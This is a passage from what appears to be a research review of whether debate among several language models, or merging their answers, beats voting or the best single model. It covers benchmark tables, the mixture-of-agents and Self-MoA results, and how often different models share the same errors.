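| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B | 42.0 | 62.8 | 62.4 | +20.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B | 62.8 | 85.1 | 82.7 | +19.9 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3B and Llama 8B | 72.6 | 81.7 | 78.5 | +6.0 | −3.2 |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B | 90.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B | 62.8 | 72.6 | 76.4 | +13.7 | +3.9 |
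| Qwen 3B and Phi-mini 3.8B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 87.4 | +2.3 | +0.5 |

Debate between the two smallest Qwen models can look like a gain of 20 points if it is measured against the smaller model, although the larger model does slightly better on its own. For teams of three different models, Srivastava and colleagues report the change from the weakest member's score. If the team includes a very small model, that change will be large almost regardless of what happens in the debate.

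The results in the stronger-member column are more favorable to mixing developers. All four same-developer pairs did worse than their stronger member, while both mixed-developer pairs did better (Phi-mini is a Microsoft model). When used alone, the two Llama models differ by about 9 points, and Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B by about 10, so the difference in ability can't easily explain why the Llama pair lost 3.2 points and the Qwen-Llama pair gained 3.9.

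Two copies of Llama 3B also improved when they debated, to 74.9% accuracy. The gain attributable to mixing developers is therefore 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Two copies of Phi-mini reached 87.7%, slightly more than Phi-mini with Qwen 3B. The results suggest a small and uncertain advantage in combining developers.

### Debate against a vote by the same team

Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the exchange between models adds anything. They drew 80 teams of three from 19 open models by developers including Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Nvidia. Each team debated 100 problems from each of four tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and CommonsenseQA. The control was a vote over nine separate answers from the same team.

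Debates averaged 88.4% and votes 89.4%. The 95% interval for voting's lead is 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a repeat with different problems gave almost the same lead, 0.9 points. Debate did better in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task. The two methods tied on MMLU, and voting led by 1.1 to 1.6 points on the other three tasks.

Giving more weight to the models that score higher alone improves the vote further and widens its lead over debate to about 1.4 points. Ferreira and colleagues checked this on new problems using the same weights, so the result doesn't depend on fitting the weights to the test questions.

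The larger teams had five participants drawn from four models, with one model appearing twice. Debate in these teams tied with a vote over 15 answers, except that debate won by 2.8 points on MMLU when the weakest model appeared twice. This was the only clear win for debate among the 20 combinations of team type and task, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Despite these results, the participants may still respond to good arguments. When most members of a team were wrong at first, debate corrected the team's answer 64% of the time in mixed teams and 43% of the time in same-model teams. In a smaller test with ten mixed teams, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added almost nothing. But these improvements are relative to a vote with one answer per model, and another six separate answers improve accuracy at least as much.

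Ferreira and colleagues also found 19 cases, all on knowledge tasks, in which a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In these cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4. They recommend pooling the votes of several small models without a debate.

Comparing the team with its best member favors the team, because the team gives nine answers and that model gives only one. Repeated sampling alone can greatly improve a weak model. Llama 3.2 3B scored 26% on CommonsenseQA with one answer and 69% with a vote over nine. The team's vote has to beat a vote over nine answers from its best member to show that using different models helps.

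Long debates also cause a technical problem that may affect other studies. A debate transcript can fill the limit on how much text a model can process at once, leaving no room for an answer, and the scoring program then counts the empty answer as wrong. In Ferreira and colleagues' same-model experiments, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than repeated sampling, and the difference vanished when they raised the limit. On a set of difficult science questions, a cap on the length of reasoning instead hurt the separate answers more. Removing the cap turned debate's apparent lead of 3.2 points into a deficit of 0.6.

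### Mixing models without any discussion

*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind ReConcile, includes the missing comparison with the best member's own vote. Its method, ModelSwitch, combines answers from several models without showing any model the others' answers. With two models and a limit of 16 answers, it first samples the stronger model eight times. If all eight answers match, it stops. Otherwise it samples the other model eight times and takes a weighted vote over all 16 answers. A model's votes count for more if its answers to the question are consistent and if it has done well on similar questions.

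ModelSwitch scored 79.7% on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, using GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. A vote over 16 answers from Gemini alone scored 75.3%, which was 4.4 points lower, and the same vote with GPT-4o mini scored 72.7%. ModelSwitch was also limited to 16 answers per question and used 10.5 on average. It also beat the better single model's vote on the five other benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested.

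Pooling can produce the right answer even when both models usually get the question wrong. Suppose each model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, but the two models have different wrong answers. With enough samples, a vote among one model's answers picks that model's wrong answer. When both models' answers are pooled, the right answer gets 40% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 30%, so the right answer wins. If both models favor the same wrong answer, it still gets 60% of the votes and pooling can't help.

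Some of ModelSwitch's advantage may come from its weighted voting rather than from combining two developers' models, because the plain majority vote it was compared with has no weights. The method also requires knowing something about which model is better. Still, this comparison is much fairer than comparing a team with a single answer, and it is the best evidence among these studies that mixing models can beat the best member at equal budget.

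Chen and colleagues also compared ModelSwitch with several kinds of debate, with a budget of 15 answers for each method. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Method | Models | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelSwitch | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 63.2 |
| One answer from the best model | | 53.0 |
| ReConcile | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 49.6 |
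| Same-model debate | GPT-4o mini | 47.6 |
| Mixed debate | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.0 |

ModelSwitch's 10.2-point lead over the best model is again a comparison with a single answer, so it overstates what mixing adds. The debate scores are surprisingly low. In a test by Li and colleagues, copies of the same model, GPT-4o mini, debated questions from the same benchmark and scored 68.0%, 20 points higher. The prompts, the sample of questions and the method of extracting final answers can all affect such scores. The table is reasonable evidence that ModelSwitch did better than debate in this setup, but not that debate usually scores below a single answer.

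### Why some mixed debates gain and others lose

A large difference in ability makes it hard for a mixed debate to beat its best member. *Learning from Self-Debate* contains a formal model that helps explain why. A participant has a probability p of giving the right answer. It reads n answers, which are right with an average probability of p̄, and combines them with its earlier belief and its own critique of the arguments. From the paper's rule for updating beliefs, it follows that

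expected change in p = (δ + w·n·(p̄ − p)) / (S + m + w·n)

Here S is the strength of the earlier belief, m is the weight of the critique, and w is the weight of each answer the participant reads. The term δ is positive if the critique favors the right answer more than the earlier belief did.

The paper applies the mathematical model to copies of one language model, for which p̄ and p are equal on average and only δ matters. In a mixed panel, the other term pulls each model's probability toward the average. Suppose two models have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each reads both answers, and these answers carry half of the total weight. If δ is zero, the probabilities move to 0.725 and 0.575, so the stronger model loses as much as the weaker one gains. The panel improves on average only if its members can tell good arguments from bad ones, and it must improve a lot to match the stronger model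 working alone.

This fits Hegazy's experiment, in which Mixtral got worse when it debated much weaker models. It also fits the pair of Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B, which are 22 points apart in accuracy and together scored 2.4 points lower than the larger model alone.

When debate is compared with a vote by the same team of models, the team's overall strength seems to matter more than the differences among its members. Ferreira and colleagues grouped their models into strong, middling and weak by how each scored alone.

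| Members of the team | Debate | Vote | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
| One of each | 90.6 | 90.9 | −0.3 |
| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.2 |
| Two middling, one weak | 84.9 | 87.1 | −2.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |

Teams with one model of each kind had the widest range of ability but lost less from debating than teams of three middling models. Only the teams of three strong models did better in debate than in a vote, by a small but statistically significant margin. One plausible reason is that stronger models judge other participants' arguments better, so δ is positive for them more often.

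The type of task also matters, but the studies disagree about how. Li and colleagues found that debate helps more with reasoning than with factual knowledge. Similarly, debate improved the accuracy of Bertalanič and Fortuna's team of Llama and Ministral on mathematics but lowered it on exam questions. This is plausible, because a model can check a calculation more easily than a claim about a fact it doesn't know. In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, however, debate lowered accuracy by more than a point compared with a vote on both mathematical tasks, but did not lower it on MMLU.

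Teams can also lose correct answers during a debate. Before debating on MMLU-Hard, at least one member of the Qwen and Llama team was right on 74.7% of the questions. That share fell to 65.0% after the debate but rose to 81.3% when the participants revised alone. For the Llama and Ministral team, it fell from 73.5% to 65.5% with debate and rose to 85.0% without it.

Those figures overstate the loss. With four answer options, at least one of ten participants guessing at random would pick the right answer 94% of the time, so a team can get a high oracle score simply by disagreeing. In the last round of both debates, participants also changed from wrong to right slightly more often than from right to wrong. The exchange mostly removed minority answers, some of which were right. These would usually have lost the final vote anyway, but a better method of choosing among the answers could have used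 them.

Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and found that in 65 of them, the participants reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but didn't become the final answer.

Better instructions can prevent some of these losses. Srivastava and colleagues told each participant to look for errors in its own answer, criticize the others' reasoning, and change its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. In debates among three copies of one model, these instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. They also halved the rate at which participants adopted a wrong answer without giving a new reason. Debate's poor results may be partly due to the simple prompts that most of these experiments use.

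### Small and superseded models

Most of this evidence comes from models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Li and colleagues' mixed panels and Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, the models paired across developers are even smaller. ModelSwitch uses commercial models, but GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024 and have long since been replaced.

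Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest models already answer nearly all the questions in the usual benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. A fair test with stronger models would need harder questions. The small gain for teams of three strong models is a reason to run such a test, although those models were strong only for their small size.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a few tests on other models, each with ten copies of one model, and the results were mixed. With Qwen2.5-32B, which is over four times the size of their main Qwen model, 95% of the copies ended the debate with the previous round's majority answer, up from 73% with the smaller model. The Qwen2.5-32B copies scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard when they debated and 63.0% when they revised alone.

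Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, did better. On MMLU-Hard, its first vote scored 86%, compared with 90% after debate and 87% after the copies revised alone. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered the score from 73% to 72%. Both changes after debate are within the margin of error for 100 questions. The copies revised only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round, so debate had little opportunity to raise or lower the scores.

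## Experiments in which one model merges the answers of several

In most of the tests so far, a majority vote did at least as well as debate. But a vote needs answers that match, and two cover letters or two summaries of the same article almost never match. Mixture-of-agents avoids this by having one more model read all the answers and write a new one. It also lets researchers isolate the effect of mixing models, because they can give the same merging model either six answers from six models or six answers from one.

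### From proposers to a merged answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the method (they are not the group behind self-consistency). In the first layer, several models, the proposers, answer the question separately. A program pastes their answers into a prompt with the original question, an instruction to combine them into one high-quality response, and a warning that some of them may be biased or wrong. In the simplest version, a single model, the aggregator, gets this prompt and writes the final answer. In longer versions, every model in the second layer gets the prompt and writes its own merged answer, and the program passes those answers on to a third layer in the same way:

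xᵢ₊₁ = P[Aᵢ₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁

Here x₁ is the question, Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) is the text that model j in layer i writes in response to the prompt xᵢ, P puts those texts into the merging instructions, and + joins two pieces of text. Each layer receives the original question and the answers from only the layer directly before it.

The main system uses six open models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks. All six write answers in each of the first two layers, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B writes the final answer, which makes 13 model calls per question.

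In one example, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", "a song by Rob Thomas". Llama 3 70B's answer identifies the song as a collaboration between Thomas, the singer of Matchbox Twenty, and the guitarist Carlos Santana. The answer from Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B includes the song's 12 weeks at the top of the American charts. The merged answer contains both facts, along with phrases from Qwen's own draft.

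The proposers don't have to defend or revise their answers. *VeriMoA* (2025), a paper on generating code for hardware design, contrasts this one-way flow with debate, which relies on interaction. Even in the middle layers, a model gets the earlier answers as a set of drafts, without being told which one it wrote. A wrong partner can talk a debater out of a right answer, while in mixture-of-agents the risk of losing a right answer lies mostly with the aggregator, which can drop one that several proposers gave.

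### The AlpacaEval result

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the system's answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and gives its probability of preferring the system's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The main score is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

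The three-layer system scored 65.1% after adjustment for answer length, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the top model on the benchmark. It beat its best member, WizardLM, by 13.8 points and the average of its six members by about 28. Without the adjustment, WizardLM scored 62.3% and the system scored 59.8%. The adjusted score is probably the better guide because it follows human preferences closely, but the system beat WizardLM only on that score.

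With the same six proposers and two layers, the score varied with the choice of aggregator, from 41.5% for Databricks' DBRX to 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B. WizardLM scored 52.9% as the aggregator, only slightly more than the 51.3% it scored alone. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B pick the best of the six answers instead of merging them into a new one, the score was much lower.

### Six models or one model six times

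Wang and colleagues measured what mixing models adds by changing only the proposers in a two-layer system, with Qwen1.5-110B always as the aggregator. The system scored 61.3% with answers from six different models and 56.7% with six answers from one model. Mixing also led by 1.9 points with three answers and by 4.3 points with two. With a single answer, the system scored 47.8%, so six answers from one model gave about two thirds of the improvement that answers from six different models gave.

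*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It comes from a Princeton group, not the one behind *M3MAD-Bench*. In their version, Self-MoA, the strongest model writes all six answers. On AlpacaEval, merging six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7%, while merging one answer from each of the six models scored 59.1%. Qwen1.5-110B merged the answers in both cases, and both systems made seven calls per question. Self-MoA also matched the original three-layer mixture with about half the calls.

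Wang and colleagues did not name the model used in the original single-proposer test, but Li and colleagues suspected it was a weaker one. The original paper also reports how each model did as the only proposer, with Qwen1.5-110B merging the answers, and these results practically settle the matter. DBRX's standalone score and the average in the last row use figures from Li and colleagues.

| Proposer | Win rate alone (%) | Win rate after merging (%) |
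|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 51.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| DBRX | 25.4 | 55.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 53.3 |
| One answer from each | 37.1 (average) | 61.3 |

Qwen1.5-110B's score of 56.7% matches the single-proposer score with six answers, so it was almost certainly the model used in that test. With WizardLM as the only proposer, the system scored 63.8%, 2.5 points more than the mixture, so the original paper already contained a result in favor of Self-MoA. The mixture scored 3.9 points above the average single proposer but below the best one, a pattern also found in many mixed debates.

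The table also gives some support for mixing models. Llama 3 is much weaker than Qwen1.5-110B when each works alone, but Qwen wrote better final answers from six Llama drafts than from six of its own. Even DBRX's drafts were nearly as useful to Qwen as its own. An aggregator may benefit from reading drafts by another developer's model, though Llama's drafts may also just have varied more.

Despite its name, "Self-MoA" used two models in the headline comparison. Microsoft's WizardLM wrote the drafts and Alibaba's Qwen merged them, so the result shows that two models did better than six. Li and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each of which wrote four drafts and merged them itself. Merging raised one version's score from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains were much smaller than the 12.6 points that WizardLM's drafts gained when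 Qwen merged them. But the Gemma models started from far higher scores, so the difference is only weak evidence that a second developer's model helps.

### What a judged win rate can show

An AlpacaEval score estimates which answers people would prefer. The length-controlled score is good evidence of this, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with human evaluations. But the judge compares two texts without checking them against a known answer, so a lead of 6.6 points doesn't mean 6.6% more of the answers are correct. A merged answer can win because it covers more points or reads better, even if it repeats a proposer's mistake.

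AlpacaEval measures preference, which can differ greatly from general ability. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 76.7% on it and GPT-4o scored 57.5%, but hardly anyone would consider the Gemma model more capable overall.

With 805 instructions, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is up to about 5 points if their scores are independent. Self-MoA's 6.6-point lead is larger than that, but the 2.5-point lead in the original paper's results is not and could be due to chance.

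Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Act*, found that which team does better can depend on whether the test measures preference or correctness. They started with the same six models in a two-layer system and repeatedly replaced the model that seemed to help least on GSM8K with another copy of the one that seemed to help most. The team ended up as copies of a single model, apparently Llama 3 70B.

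| Proposers | GSM8K (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 93.48 | 59.59 |
| Copies of one model, chosen for GSM8K | 96.21 | 55.87 |

Replacing the mixture raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.7 points and lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.7 points. The accuracy gain is probably a little too high, because the procedure chose the team by its score on GSM8K itself. The lower win rate doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since the single model was the best choice for arithmetic but not for open-ended instructions.

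### Thirteen mixtures on questions with known answers

Li and colleagues also ran tests that don't need a judge. They used three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B for competition mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 ways of dividing six answers among these models, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. Three of the mixtures contained only the two Qwen models, both made by Alibaba, and the other ten combined Alibaba and DeepSeek models.

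| Proposers | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone, one answer | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Two answers from each model | 67.89 | 42.88 | 64.38 |
| Worst of the 13 mixtures | 65.44 | 37.00 | 61.24 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Six answers from the best model | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| The same, with the best model also merging | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

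The best model, the best mixture and the worst mixture are different in each column. On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixtures scored below a single answer from the best model. On MMLU, 11 of the 13 scored above the best model alone, and the top mixture was 0.11 points behind Self-MoA.

The clear losses were on the two tasks where the models' abilities differed most. On CRUX, for instance, Qwen2-7B by itself scored only 36%, so a mixture that included many of its answers gave the aggregator mostly wrong answers.

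A weak aggregator also hurts Self-MoA. On MATH, Qwen2-7B merged six answers from the mathematics model and scored 68.42%, lower than the 69.57% that the mathematics model scored with one answer. When the mathematics model merged its own answers, the score rose to 69.80%, practically no better than not merging at all. (Its prompt limit only left room for three drafts.)

Li and colleagues report that Self-MoA beat the best mixture by an average of 3.8 points across the three benchmarks. About 1.1 points of this came from also changing the aggregator to suit the task, which they never did for the mixtures. When Qwen2-7B merged the answers in every case, the advantage was 2.7 points, and even that depends on knowing in advance which model is best for each task.

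### Quality against diversity

Li and colleagues then asked how much of a mixture's score depends on how good the proposers are and how much on how different their answers are. They created about 70 mixtures for each benchmark by varying both the combination of models and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The quality q of a mixture is the average accuracy of its six proposers, and its diversity d is the average Vendi Score (the effective number of distinct answers) over all questions. They fitted the mixture's accuracy t to the equation

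t = αq + βd + γ

after rescaling q and d so that one unit is one standard deviation among the mixtures. The coefficients α and β are therefore the expected gains, in points, from one standard deviation more quality or diversity while the other stays the same.

| Benchmark | Quality, α | Diversity, β | Variation explained, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 ± 0.18 | 1.84 ± 0.18 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 ± 0.46 | 1.42 ± 0.46 | 0.69 |
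| MATH | 4.72 ± 0.42 | 2.84 ± 0.42 | 0.76 |

Both coefficients are positive on every benchmark, so more varied answers do go with better results when quality is equal. But adding different models usually lowers the average quality, and quality has the larger coefficient. According to the equation, a change of proposers helps only if

β · (rise in diversity) > α · (fall in quality)

To offset a fall of one standard deviation in quality, diversity would have to rise by about 1.4 standard deviations on MMLU and by 3.2 on CRUX. This fits the results well, since most of the 13 mixtures helped on MMLU and none did on CRUX.

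However, the coefficients depend on how widely quality and diversity varied among these mixtures, so they are not general constants. A set of more evenly matched models, for example, would have a smaller spread in quality. Some of the diversity also came from a higher temperature, which makes even one model's answers more varied. The regression therefore shows a benefit from varied answers, but it doesn't show a separate benefit from using models of different developers.

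Average accuracy is also a crude measure of quality if the aggregator can recognize the better drafts. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to proposers close to the best one, the equation explained 88% of the variation on MMLU instead of 77%. The same change improved the fit on CRUX but slightly worsened it on MATH. They suggest that Qwen2-7B is too weak at mathematics to recognize the best drafts.

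Abdulaal and colleagues approached diversity from the other side, by removing answers from a fixed mixture. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the spread of the K answers to a question as

E = (1/K) · Σᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the embeddings. An answer that differs from the rest raises E, so the fall in E when one removes an answer shows how far it departs from the group. Abdulaal and colleagues dropped the two most unusual answers of six before merging.

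On AlpacaEval, this lowered the score from 59.5% to 58.7%. It raised accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4%, with smaller gains on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Dropping the two most typical answers instead lowered scores on six of seven benchmarks and hardly changed them on GSM8K. Unusual answers are often just wrong in mathematics, but may add something the others left out when the request is open-ended. Most of these changes are around a point or less, though, so they are modest evidence for this difference between tasks.

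### Cases in which a second model helped

Li and colleagues looked for conditions in which mixing models should do better and found a few. In one, they combined MMLU, CRUX and MATH into a single task, so that nobody could choose a specialist for each question. Merging six answers from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, scored 59.69%. Two combinations of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-Math scored 0.17 and 0.35 points higher. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that mixing does not lower accuracy here. If the user could choose the best proposer for each of the three parts, Self-MoA would score 62.73%.

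The regression also predicts that mixing should work best with models of equal strength. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B are almost exactly equal on MMLU, at 66.40% and 66.16%. Qwen2-7B merged six answers in each of these tests:

| Six proposed answers | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| All from Qwen2-7B | 69.01 |
| Three from each model | 70.73 |
| All from Llama 3.1 8B | 71.27 |

The mixture scores 0.6 points above the average of the two single-model versions and 0.5 points below the better one. Li and colleagues present this as another win for Self-MoA, but it is at least as consistent with a benefit from combining developers. In the highest-scoring version, Alibaba's model merged answers from Meta's, and the top row, the only one without a second developer's model, has the lowest score. Li and colleagues do not report a test in which Llama merged its own answers, which would help separate the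 two explanations.

An aggregator can process only a limited amount of text, so Li and colleagues also built a version that merges a few answers at a time and carries the result forward. After this system had merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, they added answers from a second model. Those from Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by about 2 points, while those from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5 points weaker than Qwen on MMLU, reduced it by more than 1.5 points. By that stage, new answers from Qwen probably repeated what the earlier ones contained, so a different model that was equally good had more to add.

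### Three frontier models merged by a fourth

All of these proposers are far behind the models of late 2026, and a stronger aggregator may gain less from the drafts. Abdulaal and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet merge answers from weaker open models that they selected for each question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the merged answers scored 93.12%, compared with 93.11% for Claude alone. A score adjusted for guessing rose more, from 90.20% to 91.85%.

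*Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested proposers that were much closer to one another in strength. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro merged the answers. On HaluEval, a test of how often models make false statements, the merged answers had an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 16.7% for Claude, the best single model. The paper reports this difference of 6 percentage points as a relative reduction of 35.9%. Merging three answers from GPT-5.4 gave an error rate of 15.6%, but GPT-5.4 was weaker than Claude, and the paper did not test merging three answers from Claude.

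Wu and colleagues later changed the models and then the benchmark. *When One Model Isn’t Enough (and You Know It)*, a blog post by guillermopower, describes an intermediate version with newer models, in which merging reduced the HaluEval error rate from 12.0% to 7.0% and used about 4.2 times as many tokens. In 41% of the merged answers that were still wrong, one proposer had given the right answer and the system had rejected it. The September 2026 version contains no HaluEval results, so the 35.9% figure is poor evidence for the value of mixing.

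The September experiment was more careful and found a much smaller effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without searching the web. For each question, Grok 4.6, from xAI, wrote a detailed analysis of the three answers, then wrote a final answer from that analysis alone. For comparison, Grok also merged the same three answers in a single step, as in a two-layer mixture-of-agents. A DeepSeek model graded every answer against a list of criteria for that question.

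| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| Merged by Grok in one step | 69.1 |
| Merged by Grok in two steps | 71.0 |

The two-step version beat the average of the three proposers by 5 points and Claude alone by 0.47 points. The 95% interval for the lead over Claude is −0.69 to +1.61, and the two-step version and Claude each won on 49 questions. A second judge's grades on 30 of the questions also showed no clear difference between them. Merging in one step scored 1.4 points lower than Claude alone.

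The two-step version led the one-step version by 1.87 points, with an interval that excludes zero. But the one-step version led by 1.69 points on the 68 questions where the provider returned the same version label for Grok in both methods, so the benefit of the separate analysis is uncertain.

Merging gained so little over Claude because the aggregator lost much of what only one model contributed and added almost nothing of its own. When all three drafts met a criterion, the two-step answer met it 99% of the time. This fell to 51% when only one draft met the criterion and 2% when none did. Together, the three drafts met about 73% of the criteria for good content, but the merged answers met only 66%.

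Some of those losses may reflect reasonable caution. One question asked about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans on a €15,000 budget. Grok's analysis excluded any ranking of insurers that didn't compare their policy wording, and the final answer repeatedly expressed doubt that the budget would be enough. The judge gave the final answer low marks on both points and scored it below all three drafts. Nobody independently checked the facts in these answers, so it's unclear whether the merged answer was worse or just less definite.

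The two steps together generated 2.9 times as many tokens as Claude did alone. With a similar number of tokens, Claude could have written three drafts and merged them itself. Wu and colleagues did not test this, so even the half-point lead may not come from using different developers' models.

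## Shared errors between models and the theory of what mixing can add

A second model is most useful on questions the first one gets wrong. If both fail on the same questions, a vote or debate between them can do little to improve accuracy, especially if they also give the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens on benchmarks and have built several mathematical models of debate to predict how much a panel can gain despite it.

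### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

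The wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would match 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. (The first figure is lower because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four.)

Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement depends on what the two models have in common.

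| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Choosing models from different developers lowers the overlap in their errors by only 2 to 7 points. On Helm, higher accuracy raises the overlap by much more, so two strong models from rival companies may share more of their mistakes than two weak models from the same company. Some pairs almost always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

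Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares a pair's agreement with how often other models give the same wrong answer to that question. Models also tend to favor options in certain positions, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusts for that by keeping each model's distribution of wrong answers.

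Some shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. But such cases are rare, and every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. Adjusting for how tempting each wrong option is helps explain why models agree, but a panel still votes for the wrong answer when most of its members choose it.

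### Different models compared with copies

A mixed panel replaces copies of one model, so the relevant comparison is between the overlap of different models and the overlap of copies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures both, using 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. A standard formula converts such a correlation r into the number of independent answers that n answers are worth:

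n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Three answers from one model are worth 1.07 independent answers, and three from different models are worth 1.37. Thirty answers from different models would be worth only 1.65, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.591, or about 1.7.

The same experiment found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. This differs from Kim and colleagues' result and suggests that much of the benefit could come from using any second model, whoever made it.

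Stronger models also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On the RewardBench benchmark, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Six frontier judges were worth about 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate. This makes it hard to choose a partner for a strong model, because the models whose errors differ most from its own also tend to make more errors.

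In forecasting, the overlap appears to be even larger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that puts the range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Events that surprise everyone contribute to any such correlation, so the comparison is fair only if the humans faced similar questions.

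### A vote worked by hand

Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If all three models succeed or fail together on half of the questions, the vote can't improve on a single model there. It scores 80% on that half and 89.6% on the other, for an average of 84.8%, so the gain falls from 9.6 points to 4.8. The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is 0.5, slightly higher than among the frontier judges.

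The same calculation gives a rough idea of what mixing models could add to a vote. With the correlations from the numerical estimates, three copies of one model would score 80.9% and three different models would score 83.9%. This is only an illustration, because those correlations come from a different kind of question. The calculation also assumes that all three models are equally accurate.

If the models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

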